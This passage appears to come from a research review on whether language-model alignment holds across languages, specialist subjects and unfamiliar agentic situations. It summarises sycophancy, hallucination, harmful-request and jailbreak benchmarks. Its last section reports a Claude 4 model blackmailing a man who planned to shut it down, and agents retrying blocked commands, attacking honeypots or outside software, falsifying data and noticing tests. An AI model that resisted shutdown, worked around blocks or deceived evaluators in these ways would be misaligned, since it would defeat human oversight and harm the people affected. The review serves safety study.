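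DeepSeek's advice about protests changed with the language of the question. When a user asked in English how to reassure a sister who thought a protest was dangerous, it helped. When the user asked in Chinese, it also helped, but it reliably discouraged the user from going.

Other differences that look cultural may be chance. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, so culture doesn't easily explain the difference.

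Piper also noticed that Claude sometimes reasoned in English before answering in the user's language, which might explain why the answers were so alike. But 15 questions in six major languages are a small sample, and several were about subjects such as domestic violence, where developers probably want the same answer everywhere.

### Uneven data as a possible cause

Anthropic does not know why the values differ. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, or that the kind of text may differ, for example if professional writing makes up more of the data in one language than in another. Conversational norms could also play a part. The researchers tested none of these explanations.

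The amount of data in each language only partly fits the pattern. Claude was most cautious, rigorous and detailed in English, which has the most text. But it was most candid in Dutch, which has far less, so quantity alone can't determine the order. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in how much Hindi preference data they receive, then compare their answers in Hindi.

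The study also shows little about rare languages, because it covers only the 20 used most on claude.ai. If scarce data does cause the shifts, they may be larger in Sinhala or Igala than in Hindi, but there is no reason to assume they would also be towards warmth.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested many more languages, on open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and invites the model to agree. One user plans to evade tax through an offshore company and asks whether taxation is basically theft. The researchers wrote two answers, one that agrees and one that refuses or disagrees, and calculated which of them the model found more probable:

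score = (1 / N) × the sum of log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because of their length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer scores higher.

The dataset has 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages, or 188,100 in total. Running them all on six models gives about 1.1 million instances. But the non-English prompts are translations, so the dataset covers only the 4,950 situations in the English set.

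Shah and colleagues class 19 of the languages as high-resource and 14 as low-resource. They call the other five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) "zero-shot" because these languages are virtually absent from the data developers normally use to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
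| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models preferred the agreeing answer more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, Gemma preferred it only slightly more often than in the high-resource ones, and Sarvam-M slightly less often. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian, and Sarvam-M's developer optimised it for Indian languages. A gap in these languages is therefore avoidable.

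In most models, the gap between zero-shot and high-resource languages was no smaller on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities and addiction, than on neutral ones, such as entertainment. For Qwen, the rate was 19.8 points higher in zero-shot languages on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points higher on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that models give no extra protection where it matters most.

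Equal gaps don't quite prove this. If a model agreed with 10% of dangerous prompts and 30% of neutral ones in English, and both rates rose by 20 points in Lao, it would still be more careful about the dangerous ones. The absolute rates are more worrying, because several models preferred the agreeing answer for over 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so any remaining protection there was weak.

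### Sycophancy or poor comprehension?

When a model chooses between two fixed answers, it can't fail a test in a rare language by writing badly. But it still has to read the prompt and both answers. Human reviewers checked the translations, but Shah and colleagues report no check that the models understood them.

A model that understood nothing and chose at random would have a sycophancy rate of 50%. Most of the rates rise towards that figure as the languages get rarer. If Qwen understood a fifth of the zero-shot prompts, behaved on those as it does in high-resource languages, and guessed on the rest, its rate would be 45.3%, close to the measured 45.2%. Guessing would therefore produce the same result as a large rise in sycophancy, though this doesn't show that Qwen was guessing.

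The wording of the answers might explain the rates above 50% for Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M, which random guessing can't. In all three examples that Shah and colleagues publish, the agreeing answer begins with "Yes" and reuses more of the user's words than the other answer does. Repeated words are easy for language models to predict. When a tokeniser splits a word into many pieces, a model that has seen the word in the prompt can predict most of the later pieces almost perfectly, which raises the average score of the answer that repeats it. The agreeing answer could therefore score higher even if the model understood neither answer.

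The same effect might explain part of the link Shah and colleagues found between sycophancy and tokens per word. They describe the good results of Sarvam-M and Gemma in Indian languages as causal evidence that tokenisation matters. But these models also had more training data in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of training data.

Prompts in which the user is right would help to show whether a model agrees with false claims because it can't recognise them or despite recognising them. Suppose a model prefers the agreeing answer for 55% of false claims in Lao. If it also does so for 55% of true claims, it isn't distinguishing true claims from false ones and needs to learn more Lao. If it agrees with 95% of true claims, it can recognise many false ones but still endorses more than half of them, and preference data that reward correcting the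 user would be a more promising remedy.

The results are good evidence that small models favour agreement more often in rare languages, and weaker evidence that they flatter users in those languages despite having the relevant knowledge. Reward models are less accurate in many languages than in English, which could weaken training against sycophancy, but this experiment didn't test that. It also didn't cover long conversations, in which a user keeps insisting, or models with more than 24 billion parameters.

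### Dialects within a language

The same kind of inequality can exist within a language. Anthropic's study treats Arabic as one language, although people in Casablanca and Baghdad speak very different varieties of it. Lucas and colleagues found a gap between standard American English and other dialects in recognising harmful content, but this doesn't show whether a model is less honest with a dialect speaker.

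However, preference training could produce such a difference. Suppose a reward model has seen hardly any comparisons in a dialect and scores a reply in it 0.5 lower than the same reply in the standard language. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the dialect reply a 38% chance of being preferred. RLHF would push the model to reply in the standard language, even to users who write in the dialect. If the penalty were large enough, a flattering reply in the standard language could also outscore a candid one in the dialect.

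Testers can check whether honesty changes with dialect by having dialect speakers rewrite prompts that contain a factual mistake, without changing what the prompts claim. If the model corrects the mistake less often in the dialect version, the difference is one of honesty as well as style.

### The culture behind written principles

Developers who train a model on written principles also have to choose whose principles to write down. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, with those of people in 90 countries. The questions cover topics on which countries disagree strongly, such as abortion, religion and military rule.

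Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya's correlation was 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the national averages.

Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. That is true of averages, but many of Claude's individual answers are common in some countries. For example, when asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, Claude always answered 10. The highest national average was 9.02, which normally means that a great many people answered 10. Claude's combination of answers may still be unusual.

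Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. A language model judged what position each reply implied. Naming a country shifted the position by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations. The position didn't change in 75% of the comparisons, and it moved towards the country's own average in 60% of the rest. Only 3.5% of all the advice left the matter to the user's own values or culture.

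The prompts named a country but did not vary the language, so these results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude's manner changes in Hindi or Arabic. The results also can't show that the written principles caused the cultural leaning. Pretraining text and human feedback may have contributed, as Pourdavood acknowledges, and Piper found similar liberal positions in ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, before Anthropic introduced its current constitution.

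### Should values be the same in every language?

*Claude's Constitution*, in its current version, is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. It calls for warmth, caution and honesty, but Anthropic notes in the values study that the document doesn't specify how these should vary between languages.

Piper argues that a model should hold the same values everywhere, and so should say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, even where most people disagree. Similar answers also let people who speak different languages argue from a shared understanding of the world.

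The best objection to uniform values is that uniform advice can ignore the circumstances of the person asking. Pourdavood points out that a user in Bangladesh gets much the same guidance about family obligations as one in Sweden, although the laws and the consequences of following it differ. A defender of uniform values can reply that the same concern for someone's safety should lead to different practical advice in different places. That is a good reply if models do adjust their advice, but Pourdavood's test can't settle whether they do, because a position on a survey scale wouldn't show an added warning about local law.

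The opposite view is that a model should adapt to local norms. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), writing as a product manager for multilingual AI, suggests that deference in Arabic and warmth in Hindi may partly reflect how speakers of those languages expect to talk. If so, imposing the bluntness of English on every language would also be a bias.

But language is a poor guide to a person's norms. More than 20 countries use Arabic, and many people write to a model in English from places where English speakers are a minority. A user may also want help with a problem that the majority's norms create, as when a young woman asks how to persuade her parents to let her study. A habit that a model learned from scraped text may not even be a norm among the language's speakers. hilaryan accepts this last point and wants people who live in each market to decide which differences to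 keep.

One compromise is to keep the standard of honesty the same in every language and let the tone vary. Claude could praise the café's menu at length in Hindi and go straight to the figures in Russian, as long as both replies said that the estimate of returning customers was too high. This rule works well for facts but is less useful for questions such as whether a son should take over the family shop when he would rather leave, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what he owes his parents.

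Tone also conveys information. A reader may take a gently worded warning to mean that the problem is small, so the Hindi speaker may open the café when the Russian speaker doesn't. Training for warmth may also affect honesty directly. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) warns that training a model to express one value can change how it expresses others, and that some values can make it more sycophantic. In Anthropic's conversations, too, more warmth tended to come with less rigour. A developer who lets tone vary by language would therefore have to check both whether every statement in a reply is true and what readers in each language conclude from it.

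## Does aligned behaviour hold in specialist and obscure subjects?

A model that answers in fluent English can still behave badly when the subject is obscure. It may help with a dangerous request because only an expert would see the danger. It may invent an answer about a little-known fact, or leave out a moral consideration that annotators seldom raise. These failures have different causes, so a model that avoids one can still show the others.

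### Harm that only an expert would recognise

Most safety tests use requests that anyone would recognise as harmful. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful requests that draw on scientific knowledge, with 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers took hazardous substances and concepts from US and international regulations and looked up their technical names, formulas and trade names. GPT-4o mini then worked these terms into requests, instructed to make each one look innocent to a general reader but harmful to an expert. The researchers dropped any term for which none of three small models gave a harmful answer.

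They sent the requests to 26 models, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke a written policy. The table shows the share of answers that broke the policy for six of the models.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 5.6% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 17.7% |
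| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4.1 broke the policy on half of these requests, but its rate can be as low as zero on AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt everyday requests. This contrast probably overstates the effect of specialist knowledge. A different, less strict grader judged the AdvBench answers, and Jiang and colleagues had selected their terms for how well they drew harmful answers from weak models. Their judge also counted any direct help as a violation, even if it was partly wrong. In addition, 28% of the requests name the hazard in plain language, so a non-expert could recognise it.

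Differences between subjects are more informative, because the method was the same for all six. Pharmacology had the highest rate in 24 of the 26 models. GPT-5's judgments matched human labels about 85% of the time, so small differences mean little. But such errors would hardly explain the 54-point gap between chemistry and pharmacology in GPT-4.1.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse in subjects that earlier safety benchmarks covered less. Pharmacology also has unusually many legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones, since patients, carers and nurses all ask about controlled drugs, so a developer may want a model to be more forthcoming there. Claude Fable 5.1's tendency to add harm-reduction advice about illegal drugs fits this explanation.

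All the models in SoSBench date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates don't describe GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The benchmark also leaves out law and finance. A request to reorganise a company's payments can be ordinary bookkeeping or a way of hiding fraud, and often only someone who knows the rules can tell which. Because the rates vary so much among the six sciences, there is little reason to assume any of them predicts the rate for financial fraud.

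### Missing knowledge or missing restraint?

A model that has no information about a substance can't help much with it. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same terms. The models usually answered yes, so most of their safe answers seem to come from safety training rather than ignorance. This is weak evidence, though, because models often overestimate their own knowledge.

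Reasoning before answering cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's violation rate in pharmacology from 78.4% to 37.4%. Reasoning adds no preference data, so much of the failure must come from how the model applied its training to an unfamiliar request. A developer might therefore reduce some failures in rare subjects without collecting preference data on them.

Removing hazardous knowledge was less successful. The researchers tested a version of Mixtral, an open model, from which training had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Its violation rate fell from 79% to 57% in biology but changed by no more than 3 percentage points in the other five subjects, including chemistry.

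Models with specialist training were no safer. Six of them, including ones for biology, medicine and chemistry, had overall rates between 59% and 92%. One of the six, a specialised version of Llama 3.1 70B, had a rate of 71.8%, compared with 54.5% for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B. Further training on specialist text can weaken a model's refusals, but these two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

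### Why rare facts lead to errors

Being honest about an obscure fact requires either knowing it or admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model, which has had only pretraining, tends to do neither. It extends an argument from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nothing else in the training text helps to predict.

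Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is then 20%. The Good-Turing estimate predicts that about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday never appeared in the text. If the model gives a date for one of these people, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

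The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of statements, and E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. With the numbers above, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 statements, they would subtract about 91 points and the bound would be useless.

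The errors arise on facts that the text leaves out, and the number of single mentions only indicates how many of those facts there are. A model could memorise all 20 million single mentions, so it won't necessarily get a fact wrong because it has seen it only once.

The theorem also does not make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent anything. Such a program is badly calibrated in their sense, because it abstains far more often than the training text does. Training after pretraining can move a model towards abstaining more often. The theorem also doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, most of which are mentioned many times. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes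 hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

### Why models go on guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, including nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so it should always guess. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

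This argument is about benchmarks, but preference data could have the same effect. An annotator who can't check an obscure claim might well prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes the opposite effect, in which training after pretraining encourages models to hedge or abstain on rare topics. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger seems to vary by model.

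An experiment in the 2026 paper shows that a model can have useful information about its own uncertainty and still not act on it. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 each of 4,326 factual questions twice, had it compare its two answers, and made it abstain if they were inconsistent. This cut its wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14% without teaching it any new facts, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%.

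The researchers also told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Do models admit ignorance of obscure things?

A test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately to distinguish ignorance from the failure to admit it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on entities from a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were equally accurate by this measure, each describing 38.8% of the entities correctly. But Llama was much more honest about the rest. It abstained on 31% of the entities and gave false answers about roughly 30%, while Gemma abstained on less than 3% and gave false answers about roughly 59%.

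The largest current comparison comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. They used an automated agent to write 6,000 questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

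hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Newer models do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it also gets about 22% wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 11% for Gemini. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did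 good.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean much on its own. On an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters, which avoids false answers mainly by not answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same problem to a lesser degree in *KGHaluBench*, declining 49% of the questions.

Made-up names offer a cleaner test of honesty, because nobody could know the answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe, with the option to answer that a species was unknown. The models invented a classification in 34% of cases overall, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 labelled 97.5% of the names unknown, though its hallucination rate on expert questions was 81%. Models seem to be much better at detecting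 an unfamiliar name than at detecting that they can't recall a detail about something familiar.

The wording of the question also matters. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six models wrongly accepted non-existent concepts 16% of the time when asked whether the concepts existed, and 33% of the time when asked what the concepts meant. The second question presupposes that the concept is real, and accepting that premise is close to sycophancy. The models that were best at rejecting invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones.

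Models show failures of both ability and honesty in medicine and law. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant symptoms. A missed diagnosis shows a lack of ability, and it is dishonest only if the model sounds surer than it should. The survey also describes models that do well on bar exams but invent answers about local statutes and little-cited cases. A model that doesn't know a statute should tell the user to look it up.

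### Moral questions that few annotators raise

Suppose a user asks how to keep a goldfish in a small bowl on a desk. A model can explain only how to clean the bowl, or it can also say that the fish needs a larger tank. Few annotators are likely to have compared two such answers, and those who did may have judged them on clarity without considering the fish's welfare.

The 2025 benchmark AnimalHarmBench estimates the risk of harm to animals from models' answers. Sentient Futures, the organisation behind it, has since released a second version, now called ANIMA, which judges a model's reasoning about animals. The organisation chose the subject partly because it thinks other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct blind spots there. That is a reasonable guess, since animals can't rate answers, but it doesn't show how rare the subject is in preference data.

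*An empirical review of the animal harm benchmark* (2026) tested whether ANIMA's scores are meaningful. The reviewer made five versions of the open model Qwen3-32B. The versions at the two extremes were instructed either to regard animals as machines without feelings, a view associated with Descartes, or to reject any bias in favour of one's own species. The benchmark ranked the five versions in the right order and detected even subtle shifts between them.

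Because the same model can score high or low depending on its instructions, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the relevant concepts or facts. It may just not apply them by default. That default could arise because hardly any comparisons in the preference data involved animals. It could equally come from plentiful data, if annotators who asked for a lobster recipe preferred the answer without a comment about the lobster. Or the developer may have decided that a model shouldn't volunteer moral views on legal activities such as eating meat.

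Consistency might help to tell these explanations apart. A model trained to stay out of the debate should do so reliably, whereas the behaviour of a model with little preference data on the subject should vary more with the wording and from run to run. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* (2026) reports that models' answers to the same question vary a great deal, which fits the lack of data slightly better. But models' word choice is partly random on every subject, so the test would need a comparison with answers on moral issues that annotators often discuss, such as racism.

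Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, also warns that nearly every model will say it cares about animals if asked, whatever advice it gives. Training a model to state this value is easier than training it to apply the value in its advice, because one comparison about caring for animals covers the question directly. The value affects the answer about the goldfish only if it carries over to requests that don't mention welfare.

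This case is difficult because people disagree about the right answer. Most people eat meat, and a model that reflects their views will score lower than one trained by animal advocates. Nearly everyone would consider a low score on requests for plain cruelty a failure, and the same goes for bad advice to an owner who wants a healthy pet. But a developer could defend either answer to a question about farming or fishing. If the developer published its policy, readers could at least tell whether the model's behaviour was intended.

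### Preference training in a new domain

Safety and honesty tests of finished models can't isolate the effect of comparisons missing from the preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) isolated this effect on the general quality of answers in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preference data from one domain and tested them in another. For one task, they trained the models on summaries of informal Reddit posts and tested them on summarising news articles. For the other, they trained the models on answers from an engineering forum and tested them on questions from a cookery forum.

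The researchers compared DPO with four other objectives. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains the model to imitate chosen answers and penalises rejected ones in the same step. PPO and GRPO are algorithms for online RLHF, and GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

They also tried several ways of adapting to the target. Mixed fine-tuning adds target examples to supervised fine-tuning but leaves the preference data unchanged. Pseudo-labelling uses synthetic data from the target for both stages. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, writes an answer to each prompt, and that answer is labelled as better than the original human one without anyone comparing them.

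The table shows the share of cases, excluding ties, in which GPT-5 nano preferred Llama's summary to a human-written one.

| Training objective | Posts, source data only | News, source data only | News, mixed fine-tuning | News, pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
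| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

With source data only, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 26 points for posts but only 2 for news, so almost none of its benefit carried over to the new domain. More of KTO's benefit carried over, with gains of 21 points for posts and 15 for news. GRPO improved news summaries by 23 points and did slightly better on posts as well. PPO did just as well on news, but its summaries of posts were worse than those from supervised fine-tuning.

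These results agree with the theory that online methods depend less on coverage, but they come from one model and one task. In OLMo, DPO on source data hardly changed the summaries in either domain, so there was no gain that could be lost between domains. GRPO raised OLMo's win rate by 9 points on posts and 4 on news compared with the untrained model, far less than in Llama.

For DPO, mixed fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate on news from 38% to 69% without any comparisons of news summaries. The order of training also mattered. With supervised fine-tuning alone, training on news and then posts gave a win rate of 56% on news, compared with 35% for the reverse order.

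Pseudo-labelling gave the highest scores, partly because of the experiment's design. The model was trained to prefer a language model's summaries to human ones, and another language model then judged whether its summaries were better than human ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the same synthetic summaries did as well as any of the preference objectives, so the gain came from good examples in the right domain rather than from learning to compare summaries. A tenth of the synthetic data, about 29,000 examples, worked about as well as the full set.

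On the forum questions, the change from engineering to cookery mattered much less. Win rates in the two domains were always within about 8 points of each other, probably because clear and direct answers are welcome in both. The judge, GPT-5 nano, may also have missed some failures. When a model trained on engineering answers was asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it explained that the vegetables hold the fat and prevent smoke and fires. It didn't mention the gravy, which a cook might have wanted to know about, but the judge tended to rate such answers as helpful.

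### The cost in diversity

To measure diversity, Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Llama summarise each of 500 texts 16 times. They measured difference in meaning as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries, so identical summaries score 0. Mixed supervised fine-tuning scored 0.30. With pseudo-labelling, the offline objectives scored 0.06 to 0.07, so the 16 summaries of a text meant nearly the same thing. The variety of their wording also fell, from about 0.86 to 0.51 on a separate scale. PPO and GRPO kept more variety than DPO and ORPO.

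This loss of variety may be welcome in summaries. The pseudo-labelled models contradicted themselves less often from one summary to the next, and news readers want the same facts each time. Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for constrained tasks where reliability matters most, and mixed fine-tuning or online training where variety matters most. Variety might be needed on uncommon subjects, because a model that has copied one teacher model's template will also repeat its mistakes, and few users will know enough to notice them.

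### How much preference data covered these subjects?

Only Karouzos and colleagues controlled the share of preference data that came from the tested domain. They compared using no data from that domain with using a large amount of synthetic data, so their results can't show what 10 or 1,000 human comparisons would do. They also didn't measure refusal or honesty, and their subjects, cookery and news, are not obscure.

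For the other failures, the link to rare preference data is an inference. Jiang and colleagues point to the subjects of earlier safety benchmarks, which may differ from the subjects of the private data that trained GPT-5 or Claude. The singleton rate describes pretraining text rather than preference data. Sentient Futures relies on a plausible assumption about feedback. A direct test would use a model with public preference data, such as Tülu 3, count the comparisons about pharmacology, chemistry and the other subjects, and check whether the model breaks the policy more often in subjects with fewer comparisons. Pharmacology might have the highest violation rate regardless of its count, because its harmful questions look so much like its ordinary ones.

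## Does aligned behaviour hold in situations that training did not include?

A situation can be new to a model, and require different behaviour from it, even when the language and subject are common. For example, the training data for an assistant that handles a company's email probably include many English emails and requests to write or summarise them. They may include far fewer cases in which the model works through a mailbox for hours with tools that send and delete messages, acts as a named employee, or gets an instruction from a manager that contradicts the user's.

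In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models ran a company's email and learned that a man who was about to shut them down was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this to a gap in training. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 harmless was chat without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

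The evidence against other causes is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that faulty rewards were not the cause, because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But their experiment used only training environments that target harmlessness, so training on coding or other tasks could still have contributed.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes new situations from new scaffolds, which are the tools and other software that turn a language model into an agent. It argues that researchers have neglected scaffolds, and that training a plain language model does not reliably change how the resulting agent behaves. Claude 4 is a good example of this, but in several later experiments, training on chat alone improved agents a great deal.

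### Between the examples and beyond them

Researchers often call any case that differs from the training data "out of distribution", however much it differs. Suppose a vision network learns to recognise forks from pictures of three- and five-tined forks. A four-tined fork is new, but it lies between the examples, so a network that has learned the general shape should recognise it. A fork with two or six tines is outside their range in one respect, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is outside it in several.

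The same distinction applies to behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned to ask before spending $10 or $1,000 of its employer's money. A $200 purchase falls between these examples, and although a $5 million purchase falls outside their range, the lesson obviously still applies. A free trial that turns into a paid contract after a year is harder, because the agent has seen no example in which accepting a free offer was a way of spending money.

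Held-out tests, which use cases kept out of training, also vary in how much those cases differ from the training ones. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defence for agents that its developers set up with 55 file-system tasks and then tested on eight other kinds of tool, including a database, a shopping site and a command line. Attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time with any of the new tools, and the overall rate was close to the file-system rate. This is good evidence that the defence works with new tools, but weaker evidence about new kinds of dilemma.

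### Tests that OpenAI kept out of training

OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after it finished training the model. In one test, a second model has just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe, and the agent fails if it retries the command or works around the block. In another, the obstacle is a warning or an access error.

A third test gives the agent extremely hard hacking exercises with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. The agent can get the answer by attacking a part of the test system that it should leave alone. OpenAI developed this test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on similar exercises. Astra's training penalised cheating on other tasks, but OpenAI did not build honeypot environments to prepare it for this test. The table shows how often the models failed at maximum reasoning effort.

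| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise contains a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |

Astra's 19% may be higher than its other two rates because an access error could result from either a rule or a technical fault, whereas the second model's message tells the agent not to try anything similar. Most of these cases had low stakes.

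OpenAI also held some attackers out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI doesn't report results for the held-out attacker separately, but even if its prompts caused every failure, Astra refused 94.6% of its biology prompts and 83% of its cybersecurity prompts. Sol refused only 5.8% of the biology prompts, but that comparison is less informative because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

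OpenAI warns that the lack of failures in these tests does not show that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI published in the same document, support this warning. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as inventing identities to get harmful code into outside software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In OpenAI's honeypot test, which also used very hard hacking exercises, Astra never attacked the forbidden target.

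Astra often suspected, correctly, that the institute's environment was simulated, so this doesn't prove that it would attack real software. The same problem affects its good results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at maximum effort, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

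The most realistic comparison used 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue each task with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap was similar after excluding tasks on which either model mentioned a test. Astra is therefore probably better behaved than Sol in ordinary coding work, although it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

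In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low", and cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations for the increase.

### Examples of good behaviour or reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people by training it on thousands of examples of Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas. This helped surprisingly little. They then had Claude write answers that both declined to misbehave and discussed its values. In a third dataset, Claude advised users who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, but faced no dilemma itself. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

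| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
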